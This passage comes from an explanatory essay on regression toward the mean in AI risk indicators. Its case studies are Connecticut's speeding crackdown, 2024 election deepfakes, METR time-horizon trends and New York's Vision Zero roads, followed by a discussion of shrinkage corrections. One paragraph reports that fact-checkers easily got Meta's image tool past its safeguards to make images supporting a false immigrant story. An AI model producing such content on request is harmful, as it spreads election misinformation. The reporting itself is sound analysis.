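After removing seasonal effects, Glass found a correlation of −0.555 between one month's change and the next month's change in the years before the crackdown. Pure noise around a fixed level produces a correlation of −1/2, which is close to that figure. A record month in Connecticut was therefore almost useless for predicting the next month, and a governor who reacted to a record month would usually have seen an improvement.

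Glass then estimated how much the death rate shifted in January 1956. Connecticut's fell by 0.15 deaths per 100 million miles, which could easily be chance. The four neighbors' rates rose by an average of 0.26, so Connecticut did better by 0.41. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6.5 percent of the time. More than 60 percent of the gap comes from the neighbors' increases, so the result depends heavily on whether those states are a good guide to how Connecticut's rate would have changed otherwise. Glass also warned that he had not corrected for regression toward the mean and did not know how to.

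Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had followed a sustained downward trend but saw "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused it. Campbell expressed more confidence a year later, mainly because of the years 1957 to 1959, which are the best evidence for the policy.

Campbell advised officials who want to know whether a policy works to choose persistent problems over momentary extremes, or to wait a year or two after a peak before acting. He ironically advised "trapped administrators", whose careers depend on a good result, to "pick the very worst year, and the very worst social unit". An AI regulator who always acts on the worst category in the worst quarter makes the same choice unintentionally.

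If the rise is real and people are being hurt, waiting to act prolongs the harm. A regulator can act at once without treating a lower next reading as proof that the policy worked.

New policies can also look worse than they are, because reformers often improve record-keeping at the same time. When Orlando Wilson reorganized the Chicago police, recorded petty thefts jumped, as he had predicted. This was largely because officers began to write down complaints they had previously left out. Recorded murders hardly changed, since police are less likely to leave a murder unrecorded. A law requiring AI companies to report incidents would probably raise the number of recorded incidents in the same way, even if it made the systems safer.

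### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024, some New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A magician in New Orleans had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to a PolitiFact review published by Poynter (2024). The same month, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying them.

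Within days the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone calls, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. The political consultant behind the call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, many of which required labels on synthetic media shortly before a vote. Meta told political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and OpenAI barred political campaigns from using its services.

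The expected surge in AI fakes did not happen. PolitiFact found many viral falsehoods about the election, but most relied on older methods, such as text posts and real images taken out of context. US intelligence officials concluded in September 2024 that AI had not "revolutionized" foreign influence operations. One widely shared video that falsely accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run used a paid actor.

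In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's worldwide database. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. In one such case, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for each of the 39 deceptive cases, making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

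#### Four possible explanations

Regression toward the mean can explain only a small part of this. It requires a series of readings that includes a high one, and nobody had a count of election deepfakes that peaked in January 2024 and then fell, only one striking event. Anyone who took the robocall as typical of the coming year because it was the most alarming event so far should have expected most later events to be less alarming. But the flood that people feared was a forecast, not an earlier reading, so its failure to arrive wasn't regression toward the mean.

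A failed forecast fits the evidence better. Fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI fakes in the American cases that the News Literacy Project collected, and more than 20 times as common in Bangladesh. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that getting false content in front of people who will believe it has always been harder than making it, and that those people are mostly partisans who will accept a crude fake. They made this argument before the election, which makes it more credible than an explanation invented afterward. They also point out that similar warnings before the 2020 election and after the release of earlier language models had not come true.

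Their evidence has gaps. They acknowledge that the database may have missed many cases, although a similar list from the German Marshall Fund had only 133 entries over a longer period. They also judged intent themselves. And the cost of making one fake without AI doesn't show the cost of making thousands of different ones for different voters, which is where AI would save the most money.

The policies may have helped too. Daniel Schiff, a policy researcher at Purdue University who helped build a database of political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that public attention, deepfake detection and bans had all mattered. Meta and OpenAI reported that their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the American candidates. Those refusals surely prevented some fakes, though nobody knows how many would have deceived anyone. The safeguards were also incomplete. PolitiFact easily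 got Meta's tool to make images that supported the false story about Haitian immigrants eating pets.

American state laws can't be the main explanation, because AI fakes also had less effect than people feared in India, Indonesia and other countries where those laws don't apply. A sharper test would compare the sixteen states that had laws with the others, as Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with its neighbors, but neither review includes this comparison. The companies' safeguards are harder to judge because many of them applied around the world, and one would expect low numbers everywhere whether the safeguards worked or the threat was small to begin with. Meta's 2023 release of a language model that anyone could download is a partial test, since the company can't control how people use their own copies. Kapoor and Narayanan found no evidence that it had led to large-scale persuasion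 of voters, which suggests that safeguards weren't the only reason the numbers stayed low.

A problem can also seem to disappear because people stop looking for it. That is unlikely to explain the low numbers before the vote, when fact-checkers and researchers were searching for AI fakes, but it could easily explain a fall after November 2024, when reporters and the people maintaining the election databases moved on.

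The reviews therefore support the view that the forecast of a flood of AI fakes misleading voters on a large scale was wrong. They can't show how much the companies' safeguards reduced a smaller threat. Without a regular count from before and after the policies, no statistical correction could separate the safeguards' effect from the forecast's error.

### Dropping a measure while the risk remains

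An election can pass without a damaging deepfake even when the risk is substantial, so one such election is a weak reason to stop tracking them. If each presidential election had a 30 percent chance of a damaging last-minute deepfake, there would be a 70 percent chance of seeing none in 2024. The many other elections that year make a high average risk less likely, but they are weaker evidence about any particular close race or about later, better tools.

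Political fakes continued. The incidents that the AI Incident Database added the following winter included a fake television broadcast from October 2025, which falsely announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from Ireland's presidential election, and a fake video of Senator Jon Ossoff from November 2025, which a rival's campaign had allegedly made.

A measure can also be too narrow to capture the harm that remains. Kapoor and Narayanan excluded four of the 78 cases because they considered financial scams using politicians' faces a different problem. By early 2026, such scams were the largest group in Atherton's roundup. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn about nonconsensual sexual images and about politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as AI. Poynter describes how Donald Trump falsely claimed that a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. A count of election deepfakes would miss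 false claims like this because they don't involve a deepfake.

Regression toward the mean also affects measures that are dropped. If the committee drops whichever of its forty measures has just fallen most, that measure will be about 85 when it is dropped and about 100 the next quarter, when nobody is tracking it. The mistake is worse if the risk has grown and one low reading happens to hide the rise. If the committee starts tracking the measure again after the next scandal, it will have another high first reading and a gap in the recent data.

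## When a sharp rise is real and continues

Measures of what AI models can do have mostly kept climbing, and people who expected a sharp rise to fade have often been wrong. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd reports that AI researchers, the public, forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics and he himself all expected slower progress than occurred. By early 2025, progress had recently sped up, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would "continue or revert to the mean". His forecasts often fell halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued.

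A committee that discounts every jump would have made the same mistake. Regression toward the mean still applies to an indicator with a rising trend, but the committee has to work out whether to expect the level or the growth rate to return to its average, or neither for a long time.

### Levels and growth rates

Suppose three indicators each stand at 100 and jump to 120 in one quarter.

The first is flat apart from noise, like the count of voice frauds. Its real level is still 100, so the next reading should be about 100.

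The second keeps every gain. It usually rises by 5 points a quarter, and chance makes some quarters better or worse, but the effects of chance never reverse:

next level = current level + 5 + chance

The best forecast after the jump is 125, because only the growth returns to its average, falling from 20 points to 5. A model's ability might behave this way if developers keep every improvement they find and build on it.

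In the third, growth is itself persistent. Suppose 80 percent of any growth beyond the usual 5 points carries over to the next quarter:

next growth = 5 + 0.8 × (latest growth − 5) + chance

The next rise should then be 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17 points. This could happen if the jump came from a new training method that developers keep refining for years.

| Quarters after the jump | Flat with noise | Keeps every gain | Persistent growth |
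|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 100 | 125 | 137 |
| 2 | 100 | 130 | 152 |
| 4 | 100 | 140 | 175 |

Past readings can help a committee tell which kind of series it has. The correlation between one change and the next is −1/2 in the flat series, 0 in the second and 0.8 in the third. But measurement noise can make the third series look like the second. If the noise in each reading has the same variance as the real growth, the third series' correlation drops to about −0.07. An estimate of the correlation from only six changes also has a standard error of about 0.4.

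The answer also depends on the scale. Todd says he had underrated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark, which on a logarithmic scale is as large as a rise from 10 to 20. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so growth can be steady on one scale and accelerating on another. Lewis is right about capability in general, but a committee can still forecast a particular measure on a particular scale and check whether the forecast comes true.

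### One hour in March 2025

The best-known test of this kind concerns time horizons, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

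probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 1/2. The model therefore succeeds half the time when t equals its time horizon, h. The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, and a model usually finishes them several times faster.

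The horizon had grown from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour by March 2025, and nobody had good reason to expect it to fall back to a few minutes. The dispute was over the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (about seven months; 95 percent confidence interval 166 to 240 days). For models released in 2024 alone, the doubling time was 143 days, or about 4.7 months, which people often round to four. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) even gives four months as the original chart's finding.

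These rates lead to very different forecasts for November 2026, 20 months later.

| Assumed doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 5.1 months (average of the 7- and 4-month growth rates) | 3.9 | 15 hours |
| 143 days | 4.3 | 19 hours |
| 4 months | 5.0 | 32 hours |

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes a doubling every 4.2 months. The halfway forecast of 15 hours was little more than half the reported 27, and even a doubling every 143 days (about 4.7 months) was too slow.

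However, the halfway forecast was reasonable in March 2025. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent trend because it rested on only seven leading models. Five months later, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time for 2024 was about 185 days, which would have led to a forecast of only 10 hours.

The tasks may also have made 2024 look unusually fast. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis, finds that the time people need for a task is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relation has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through much of the easier range in 2023 and 2024. A forecaster who knew this would have had good reason to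 expect slower growth afterward, but growth did not slow.

### How much to trust the 27 hours

METR changed its tasks during those 20 months. The November 2026 results include much longer and more open-ended tasks than the original set, which had too few long tasks to measure the newest models. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

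In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast that AI time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and raised the forecast to over 100 hours.

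By late November the best public model had reached 27 hours, much closer to the January forecast than to the March one. At the current pace, reaching 100 hours would take almost seven more months. The March forecast looks like an overreaction to one noisy reading within a trend that was real and fast.

Part of the gap probably comes from the new tasks, though. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it should have reached about 68 hours by November. Either the February reading was too high, growth was slower than that, or the new tasks produce lower readings than the old ones. If the new tasks are the reason, growth since March 2025 was faster than the measured rise from one hour to 27.

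The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope.

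This protection fails if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the results would understate recent growth.

### What Todd's scorecard can show

Todd's largest miss was on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a forecasting panel, and predicted that the best score would be 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent by September 2026. He also predicted 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models already scored 53 percent at the end of 2025.

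The panel collected these forecasts before the results came in, so nobody could have picked the questions for how far the scores later rose. The numbers in Todd's March 2025 article are weaker evidence, because he says they weren't formal forecasts and he graded them himself. He judged about three to be on track and three or four to be too slow. He also wrote the October 2026 review knowing which fields had surprised people. One of its most striking comparisons comes from mathematics, where progress has been among the fastest. In a 2024 survey, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in that field.

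Choosing forecasts in other ways gives different results. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest public predictions about AI", and only one of the five settled by August had come true. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so a tracker that selects them will mostly contain overestimates. Five cases is also a very small sample.

A better counterexample is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, because it made its predictions in advance. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantifiable measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate later raised to about 75 percent. Todd similarly finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Progress was therefore faster than most forecasts predicted, but slower than the boldest ones did.

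Todd's misses are also not independent evidence. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro probably rose for many of the same reasons, so someone who misjudged one was likely to misjudge the other. The outcomes of Todd's three other panel forecasts fell within his stated ranges, including the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The record is a strong warning against assuming that AI progress will slow down, but it can't show how often periods of acceleration last because it covers only one.

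Regression toward the mean can help raise scores on a new benchmark. Kwa and colleagues note that the makers of some benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, deliberately kept questions that the best models of the time got wrong. Some of those wrong answers were bad luck, so the same models would do a little better on a second attempt. This can inflate the first improvement after a benchmark's release, but it can't bring scores close to 100 percent.

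### Telling a lasting shift from a spike

A persistent shift is a lasting change in an indicator's underlying level or growth rate, so later readings do not return to the old average. The deepfake count that stayed high for 43 months was a shift in level, and the faster growth of time horizons appears to be a shift in growth rate. Repeated measurement, independent measures and a known cause can help a committee recognize such a shift early.

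#### Repeated measurement

The readings that first drew attention to a jump can't confirm it, so the committee needs new ones, which for a growth rate come from testing later models. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year so far. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and METR's estimate in November was the same. By then the evidence for the faster pace no longer depended on a handful of models from 2024.

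A trend line through the whole history would have hidden the acceleration. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR combined new and old estimates and found a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before (METR, 2026). The figure didn't change because most of the years in the calculation came before the acceleration.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, used a better method. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. A curve that merely fits a lucky peak will predict later data badly.

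On three of four measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and another to all other models. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up but not exactly how fast it had become.

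#### Independent measures

Epoch AI's three accelerating measures were METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and a general index of capabilities. All three depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to do better. Their shared acceleration is therefore weak evidence of acceleration in other kinds of work.

The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve in five attempts without outside tools. It showed steady progress and no acceleration. A separate analysis, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, found a doubling time of 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026. WeirdML therefore supports the fast growth rate but not a recent acceleration. It is a weak test for acceleration because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

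Evidence that doesn't come from benchmarks is less favorable. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

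A constant gap of that size would be compatible with equally fast growth in both places. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. That is only four months at one company, so it could be a lull. For now, the case for a persistent shift is strong for tasks with checkable answers and much weaker for work that depends on judgment.

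#### A known cause

A sharp rise is more likely to last if it has a lasting cause. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, together with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Developers kept these methods, which is a good reason to expect the gains to last. The faster growth rate is less certain to last, because a method can speed up progress for a while and then stop doing so. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's data showed no slowdown by November 2026.

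Another cause may have taken over by then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI systems helping with AI research. If that is right, growth could sustain itself, since faster progress would produce better tools for further progress. Outsiders can't check much of the case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

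People can almost always find a cause after a jump, so an explanation is stronger if it predicts something they haven't yet seen. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML showed no acceleration because developers hadn't trained models for such restricted conditions. If so, WeirdML scores should rise faster once developers train for those conditions.

### The cost of waiting for confirmation

Waiting another quarter does little harm if an indicator is flat and noisy, but an indicator that doubles every 3.6 months will be 1.8 times as high by the time the committee acts. After six months it will be 3.2 times as high, and after a year ten times.

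Confirming that a trend has sped up can take more than a year. Growth with a doubling time of four months is only about 0.11 doublings a month faster than growth with a doubling time of seven. Suppose each reading has an independent standard error of half a doubling, so it is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.4. The change between two readings then has a standard error of about 0.7 doublings, and the two forecasts take about 13 months to differ by twice that. By then the horizon will have grown almost fourfold at the slower pace or nearly tenfold at the faster one.

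The real wait can be shorter because testers can use many models instead of two. Kwa and colleagues also found that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, so they partly cancel when models are compared, as they do on leaderboards.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates these delays, using METR's data as an example. A detection lag is the time between a model gaining a risky ability and a test revealing it. In the simulations, the usual approach to tracking risks led to substantial lags when testers had limited budgets. Bova recommends using METR's logistic curve more widely where it is appropriate, because it reduces the lag. The curve draws on tasks of every length, so better results on short, cheap tasks can raise the estimate before anyone has run many long ones. That advantage depends on success falling smoothly as tasks get longer, and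 the kink between 2 and 30 minutes is an exception to that pattern.

METR's own measurements had such a delay. It warned about readings above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, and published results on much longer tasks on November 20. At the pace METR reported, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 3.4 between those dates.

A committee can respond to a jump without accepting the peak as real or waiting a year. If a capability measure was already rising, the committee can immediately pay for longer test tasks and more frequent tests, which cost little if the jump turns out to be noise. Expensive or hard-to-reverse actions can wait for another reading, unless the harm would be so severe that a delay of even a few months is too risky. The same jump in a count of voice frauds that has been flat for years is much less urgent, but it justifies a quick check of the reports.

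## Correcting an indicator that has already been chosen

Suppose the committee put the count of voice frauds on its watch list after a reading of 130, when the long-run average was 100. It can still correct the number if it ignores the readings that prompted the choice, adjusts the peak toward an average, compares the count with measures it didn't choose, or accounts for use, reporting delays and press attention. These corrections remove different errors, so the committee may need more than one.

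### Judging only on later readings

An indicator's selection window is the period whose data led someone to choose it. The committee can discard the data from that window and judge the indicator on later readings. If the noise is independent from quarter to quarter, those readings will be right on average, and the committee doesn't need to know how many measures it considered or how reliable they are.

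A peak inflates the average for as long as it stays in the data. If the real level is 110, a peak of 130 and the next three readings will average about 115. Without the peak, the average will be about 110.

The main drawback of using new readings is the wait. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, one new reading can't distinguish 110 from 100, and the average of a full year of new readings still has a standard error of 5 points. The definition of a voice fraud also has to stay the same for that year. If a press campaign inflates the count for two more quarters, the committee has to discard those as well. Waiting doesn't help on a benchmark that keeps the same tasks.

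A committee that can't wait can split its existing data, using one half to choose and the other to estimate. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared this with other corrections in simulated experiments. A variant called cross-fitting, which swaps the two halves and averages the results, removed nearly all the bias when the candidates were almost equal. But choosing with half the data makes wrong choices more likely. By their formula, if the better of two candidates leads by one standard error, a committee will choose the wrong one 16 percent of the time with the full data and 24 percent of the time with half.

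Berman and colleagues therefore recommend using all the data when the goal is only to pick the best candidate. When one candidate was far ahead, its uncorrected estimate was also the most accurate. Splitting a month's incident reports at random removes some of the luck in individual reports, but a press campaign still inflates both halves.

### Shrinking the reading toward an average

Shrinkage moves an extreme estimate toward an average in proportion to its unreliability:

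estimate = average + reliability × (reading − average)

The result is a best guess at the indicator's real level, and the committee can calculate it immediately. The table shows the results for three indicators that all read 130, using three different averages.

| Average used | Reliability 0.9 | Reliability 0.5 | Reliability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indicator's own past average, 100 | 127 | 115 | 106 |
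| The current average for similar frauds, 120 | 129 | 125 | 122 |
| The level the old trend predicted, 126 | 130 | 128 | 127 |

The choice of average barely affects the estimate for the most reliable indicator, but it moves the estimate for the least reliable one from 106 to 127. An indicator's own past average suits a count that has been flat for years, and the old trend suits one that has been climbing steadily. A group average is useful for a new indicator with no history. The table keeps each indicator's reliability fixed to show the effect of the average alone. In practice the committee has to recalculate reliability for each row, because it depends on how much of the variation around that row's average is real.

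Shrinkage can also change which indicator looks most worrying. If the average is 100, a reading of 130 with reliability 0.2 shrinks to 106, while a reading of 120 with reliability 0.9 shrinks only to 118.

Estimating the reliability takes many measures or a long series. If the true reliability is 0.5, an estimate from two readings of each of forty measures has a standard error of about 0.12. With only five measures, the standard error is nearly 0.4. If a committee kept records only for the measures on its dashboard, those measures also don't represent the rest, because the committee chose them for their extreme readings.

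AI evaluators already use shrinkage when they have few results. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) predicts a system's success rate on a benchmark by combining its results with the average of public results, which counts as much as two test outcomes. If the public average is 70 percent and the system passes one task out of four, the estimate is (2 × 0.7 + 1)/(2 + 4), or 40 percent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that strong shrinkage within a single benchmark with few results makes models look more alike. Combining benchmarks that have some models in common can give more stable estimates.

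#### When the extreme reading is real

Uniform shrinkage is least accurate for a measure that is truly exceptional. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested it on 167 experiments that Meta ran and later repeated on new samples. Uniform shrinkage predicted the repeat results with 12 percent less error than the raw estimates did, but it pulled the strongest results down too far.

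The hybrid method reduced the error by 21 percent. It shrinks small deviations from the average heavily and large ones lightly, on the theory that ordinary noise rarely produces a very large deviation. Suppose real levels average 100, and both real levels and noise have a standard deviation of 10 points. Uniform shrinkage turns a reading of 130 into 115 and a reading of 160 into 130, whereas the hybrid method gives 121 and 154.

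In the earlier example with 990 true values of 0 and ten of 6, the hybrid method would estimate about 5.4 from a reading of 6, compared with 1.6 for the simple rule. But the method assumes normally distributed noise. A viral story can raise an incident count far more than ordinary noise would, and the hybrid method would include most of that rise in its estimate of the true value.

### Comparing with measures nobody chose

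A comparison series is a similar measure that the committee did not pick. Its later readings help show what would have happened anyway, as figures from neighboring states did for Connecticut's crackdown on speeding.

The committee has to compare the chosen measure with others that also rose sharply. In the invented example of forty measures with no real changes, the largest rise averages about 30 points and the next three average about 25, 21 and 19. Suppose the committee sends a letter only about the measure with the largest rise. That measure will fall by about 15 points the next quarter, and the other three will fall by about 11 on average. All four lose half of their rise, so the letter made no difference. If the committee had instead used all 39 other measures for comparison, it would have credited the letter with the whole 15 points, because their average barely moves.

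One quarter's comparison can detect only a large effect. With this much noise, the letter would have to cut the count by about 28 points to stand out clearly from the three runners-up. Many more comparison measures would lower that only to about 24, because the chosen measure is noisy too. The comparison can also understate the letter's effect if the companies that received it also acted against other kinds of fraud.

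Two measures with the same recent reading may still not be comparable. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* reports that matching groups on their earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. Suppose voice fraud usually stands at 100 and card fraud at 130, and both read 130 this quarter. Only voice fraud should be expected to fall, because card fraud is already at its usual level.

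A health-care study, *Assessing the effect of a regional integrated care model over ten years*, describes a way to avoid an arbitrary cutoff for "similar". It models how regions' starting levels relate to their later trends, then predicts the trend for a comparison region that started at the same level as the one under study. A committee could do the same with its forty measures, but only if it had kept the readings for the measures it did not choose.

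### New York's priority roads

New York City's use of Vision Zero, a strategy that aims to eliminate traffic deaths mainly by slowing cars, is a worked example with real data. In 2014 the city reviewed where people had been killed or seriously injured between 2009 and 2013. In 2015 it prioritized those places for engineering, enforcement and education. They made up about a third of the city's road segments and had about 70 percent of its pedestrian deaths.

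Auerbach, Eshleman and Trangucci (2018) report in *A Hierarchical Bayes Approach to Adjust for Selection Bias in Before-After Analyses* that pedestrian deaths on the priority roads then fell from an average of 99 a year to 72 in 2016, a drop of 27 percent. Deaths on all the other roads rose by 20 percent.

Auerbach and colleagues explain this pattern with an imaginary city of a hundred roads, each with a 10 percent chance of one death a year. Ten roads have a death, and the city selects those ten but does nothing to them. The next year, deaths on the ten selected roads fall from ten to one, a 90 percent drop, and deaths on the other ninety rise from zero to nine. They consider it implausible that Vision Zero caused many deaths on New York's other roads, so they take the 20 percent rise there as a sign that selection explains part of the fall on the priority roads.

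#### Three answers from the same deaths

They first tried Robbins' formula, a form of shrinkage that uses only the number of roads with each death count:

expected deaths on a road that had x = (x + 1) × (roads with x + 1 deaths) ÷ (roads with x deaths)

Over the five years, 632 segments had one death and 40 had two. The expected number of deaths on a segment that had one is therefore 2 × 40/632, or about 0.13, over the next five years. The expected deaths on all the priority segments add up to 52 a year. Since 72 people died in 2016, Vision Zero would appear to have increased deaths by 38 percent.

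Auerbach and colleagues reject that answer because the formula treats all roads with the same death count alike. A quiet street at the edge of the city and a busy four-lane road get the same estimate if neither had a death, but the busy road is more dangerous and more likely to be a priority. The formula therefore shrinks the estimates for priority roads toward an average that is too low for them.

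Their hierarchical Bayes model estimates a separate expected number of deaths for each type of road, using features such as speed limits, signs, lighting and layout. For types with few deaths, it also uses data from similar types. Their data covered 2,404 pedestrian deaths in twelve American cities from 2010 to 2015, but they held back the 2015 deaths to test the model's predictions. The model estimated a reduction of about 18 percent on New York's priority roads, two-thirds of the apparent benefit. That implies about 88 deaths a year without the policy, so roughly 11 of the drop of 27 deaths came from selection and 16 from Vision Zero or other changes since 2013.

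The estimate is imprecise. The 90 percent interval runs from a 1 percent to a 40 percent reduction, and the model gives a 4 percent chance that the policy prevented no deaths. In a check against New York's deaths in 2015, only 12 percent of the model's predictions exceeded the actual number. If the model also predicted too few deaths on the priority roads, it understated the benefit.

Most AI incident data could not support such a model, because few categories have enough cases or records nearly as detailed as those for roads.

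### Adjusting for use, delay and attention

The corrections so far deal with noise, not with changes in use or reporting. Abraham and colleagues adjust incident counts first for reporting delay, then exposure, then media attention. Suppose the database has 60 voice frauds for this quarter and had 50 for the same quarter last year.

1. **Delay:** if only three-quarters of this quarter's reports have arrived, the final count will be about 80.
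2. **Exposure:** if the number of users has doubled from one million to two million, the rate has fallen from 50 to 40 per million users.
3. **Attention:** if press interest has made each fraud 25 percent more likely to be reported, the comparable rate is 32.

The raw count rose by 20 percent, while the risk per user fell by 36 percent. The adjusted number of frauds still rose from 50 to 64, so more people are being harmed. A committee deciding whether the tool has become safer needs the rate, and one planning help for victims needs the total.

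Each step relies on a figure that could be wrong. The delay correction is accurate only if reports still arrive as quickly as they used to. Exposure data as good as California's records of self-driving miles are rare. The attention correction can remove a real increase if people search for news about voice fraud because more of them have been defrauded. In the deepfake data, the estimated effect of search interest on incident counts was not statistically significant (p = 0.121), so the size of the correction was uncertain.

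When nobody knows the reporting rate, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single corrected number. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how much unreported incidents could change an apparent difference. Suppose reports rise from 100 to 150, and the share of harms reported in each year could be anywhere from 25 to 50 percent. The change in the actual number of harms could then be anywhere from a 25 percent fall to a tripling.

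The paper recommends records of near misses (failures caught before they cause harm) and access to companies' own audit data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers pool claims, near misses and policyholders' data in standard formats, and set prices using records of how customers use AI. Such data would improve the count of harms and the measure of exposure.

### Deciding when to act

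One objection to shrinkage is that it can delay action against a real danger. Suppose the committee considers a true level above 120 dangerous. If it takes the reading of 130 at face value, with a standard error of 10, it puts the probability of danger at 84 percent. With a reliability of 0.5, the shrunk estimate is 115 with a standard error of about 7, and the probability falls to 24 percent.

If the real level has risen to 130 and the next two readings are also 130, the estimate will climb to 120 and then 122.5. A committee that acts only when danger is more likely than not will wait for the third reading, which comes half a year after the first.

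The remedy is to change the threshold for acting and leave the estimate alone. Acting has the lower expected cost when

probability of danger > F/(F + M)

Here F is the cost of a false alarm, and M is the cost of failing to act on a real danger.

| Cost of a missed danger | Act if the probability exceeds | Decision at 24 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 50% | Wait |
| 3 times a false alarm | 25% | Wait, but only just |
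| 9 times a false alarm | 10% | Act |
| 99 times a false alarm | 1% | Act |

The estimate is 115 in every row. A committee that expects a missed danger to do nine times as much harm as a false alarm should act after the first reading, even though it thinks the level is probably below 120.

If the committee skips the shrinkage and treats 130 as the real level, a later reading of 115 would look like a success even if the committee's action had no effect. The shrunken estimate also depends on the average being up to date. If later readings show a persistent shift, the committee should replace the old average instead of continuing to shrink toward it.

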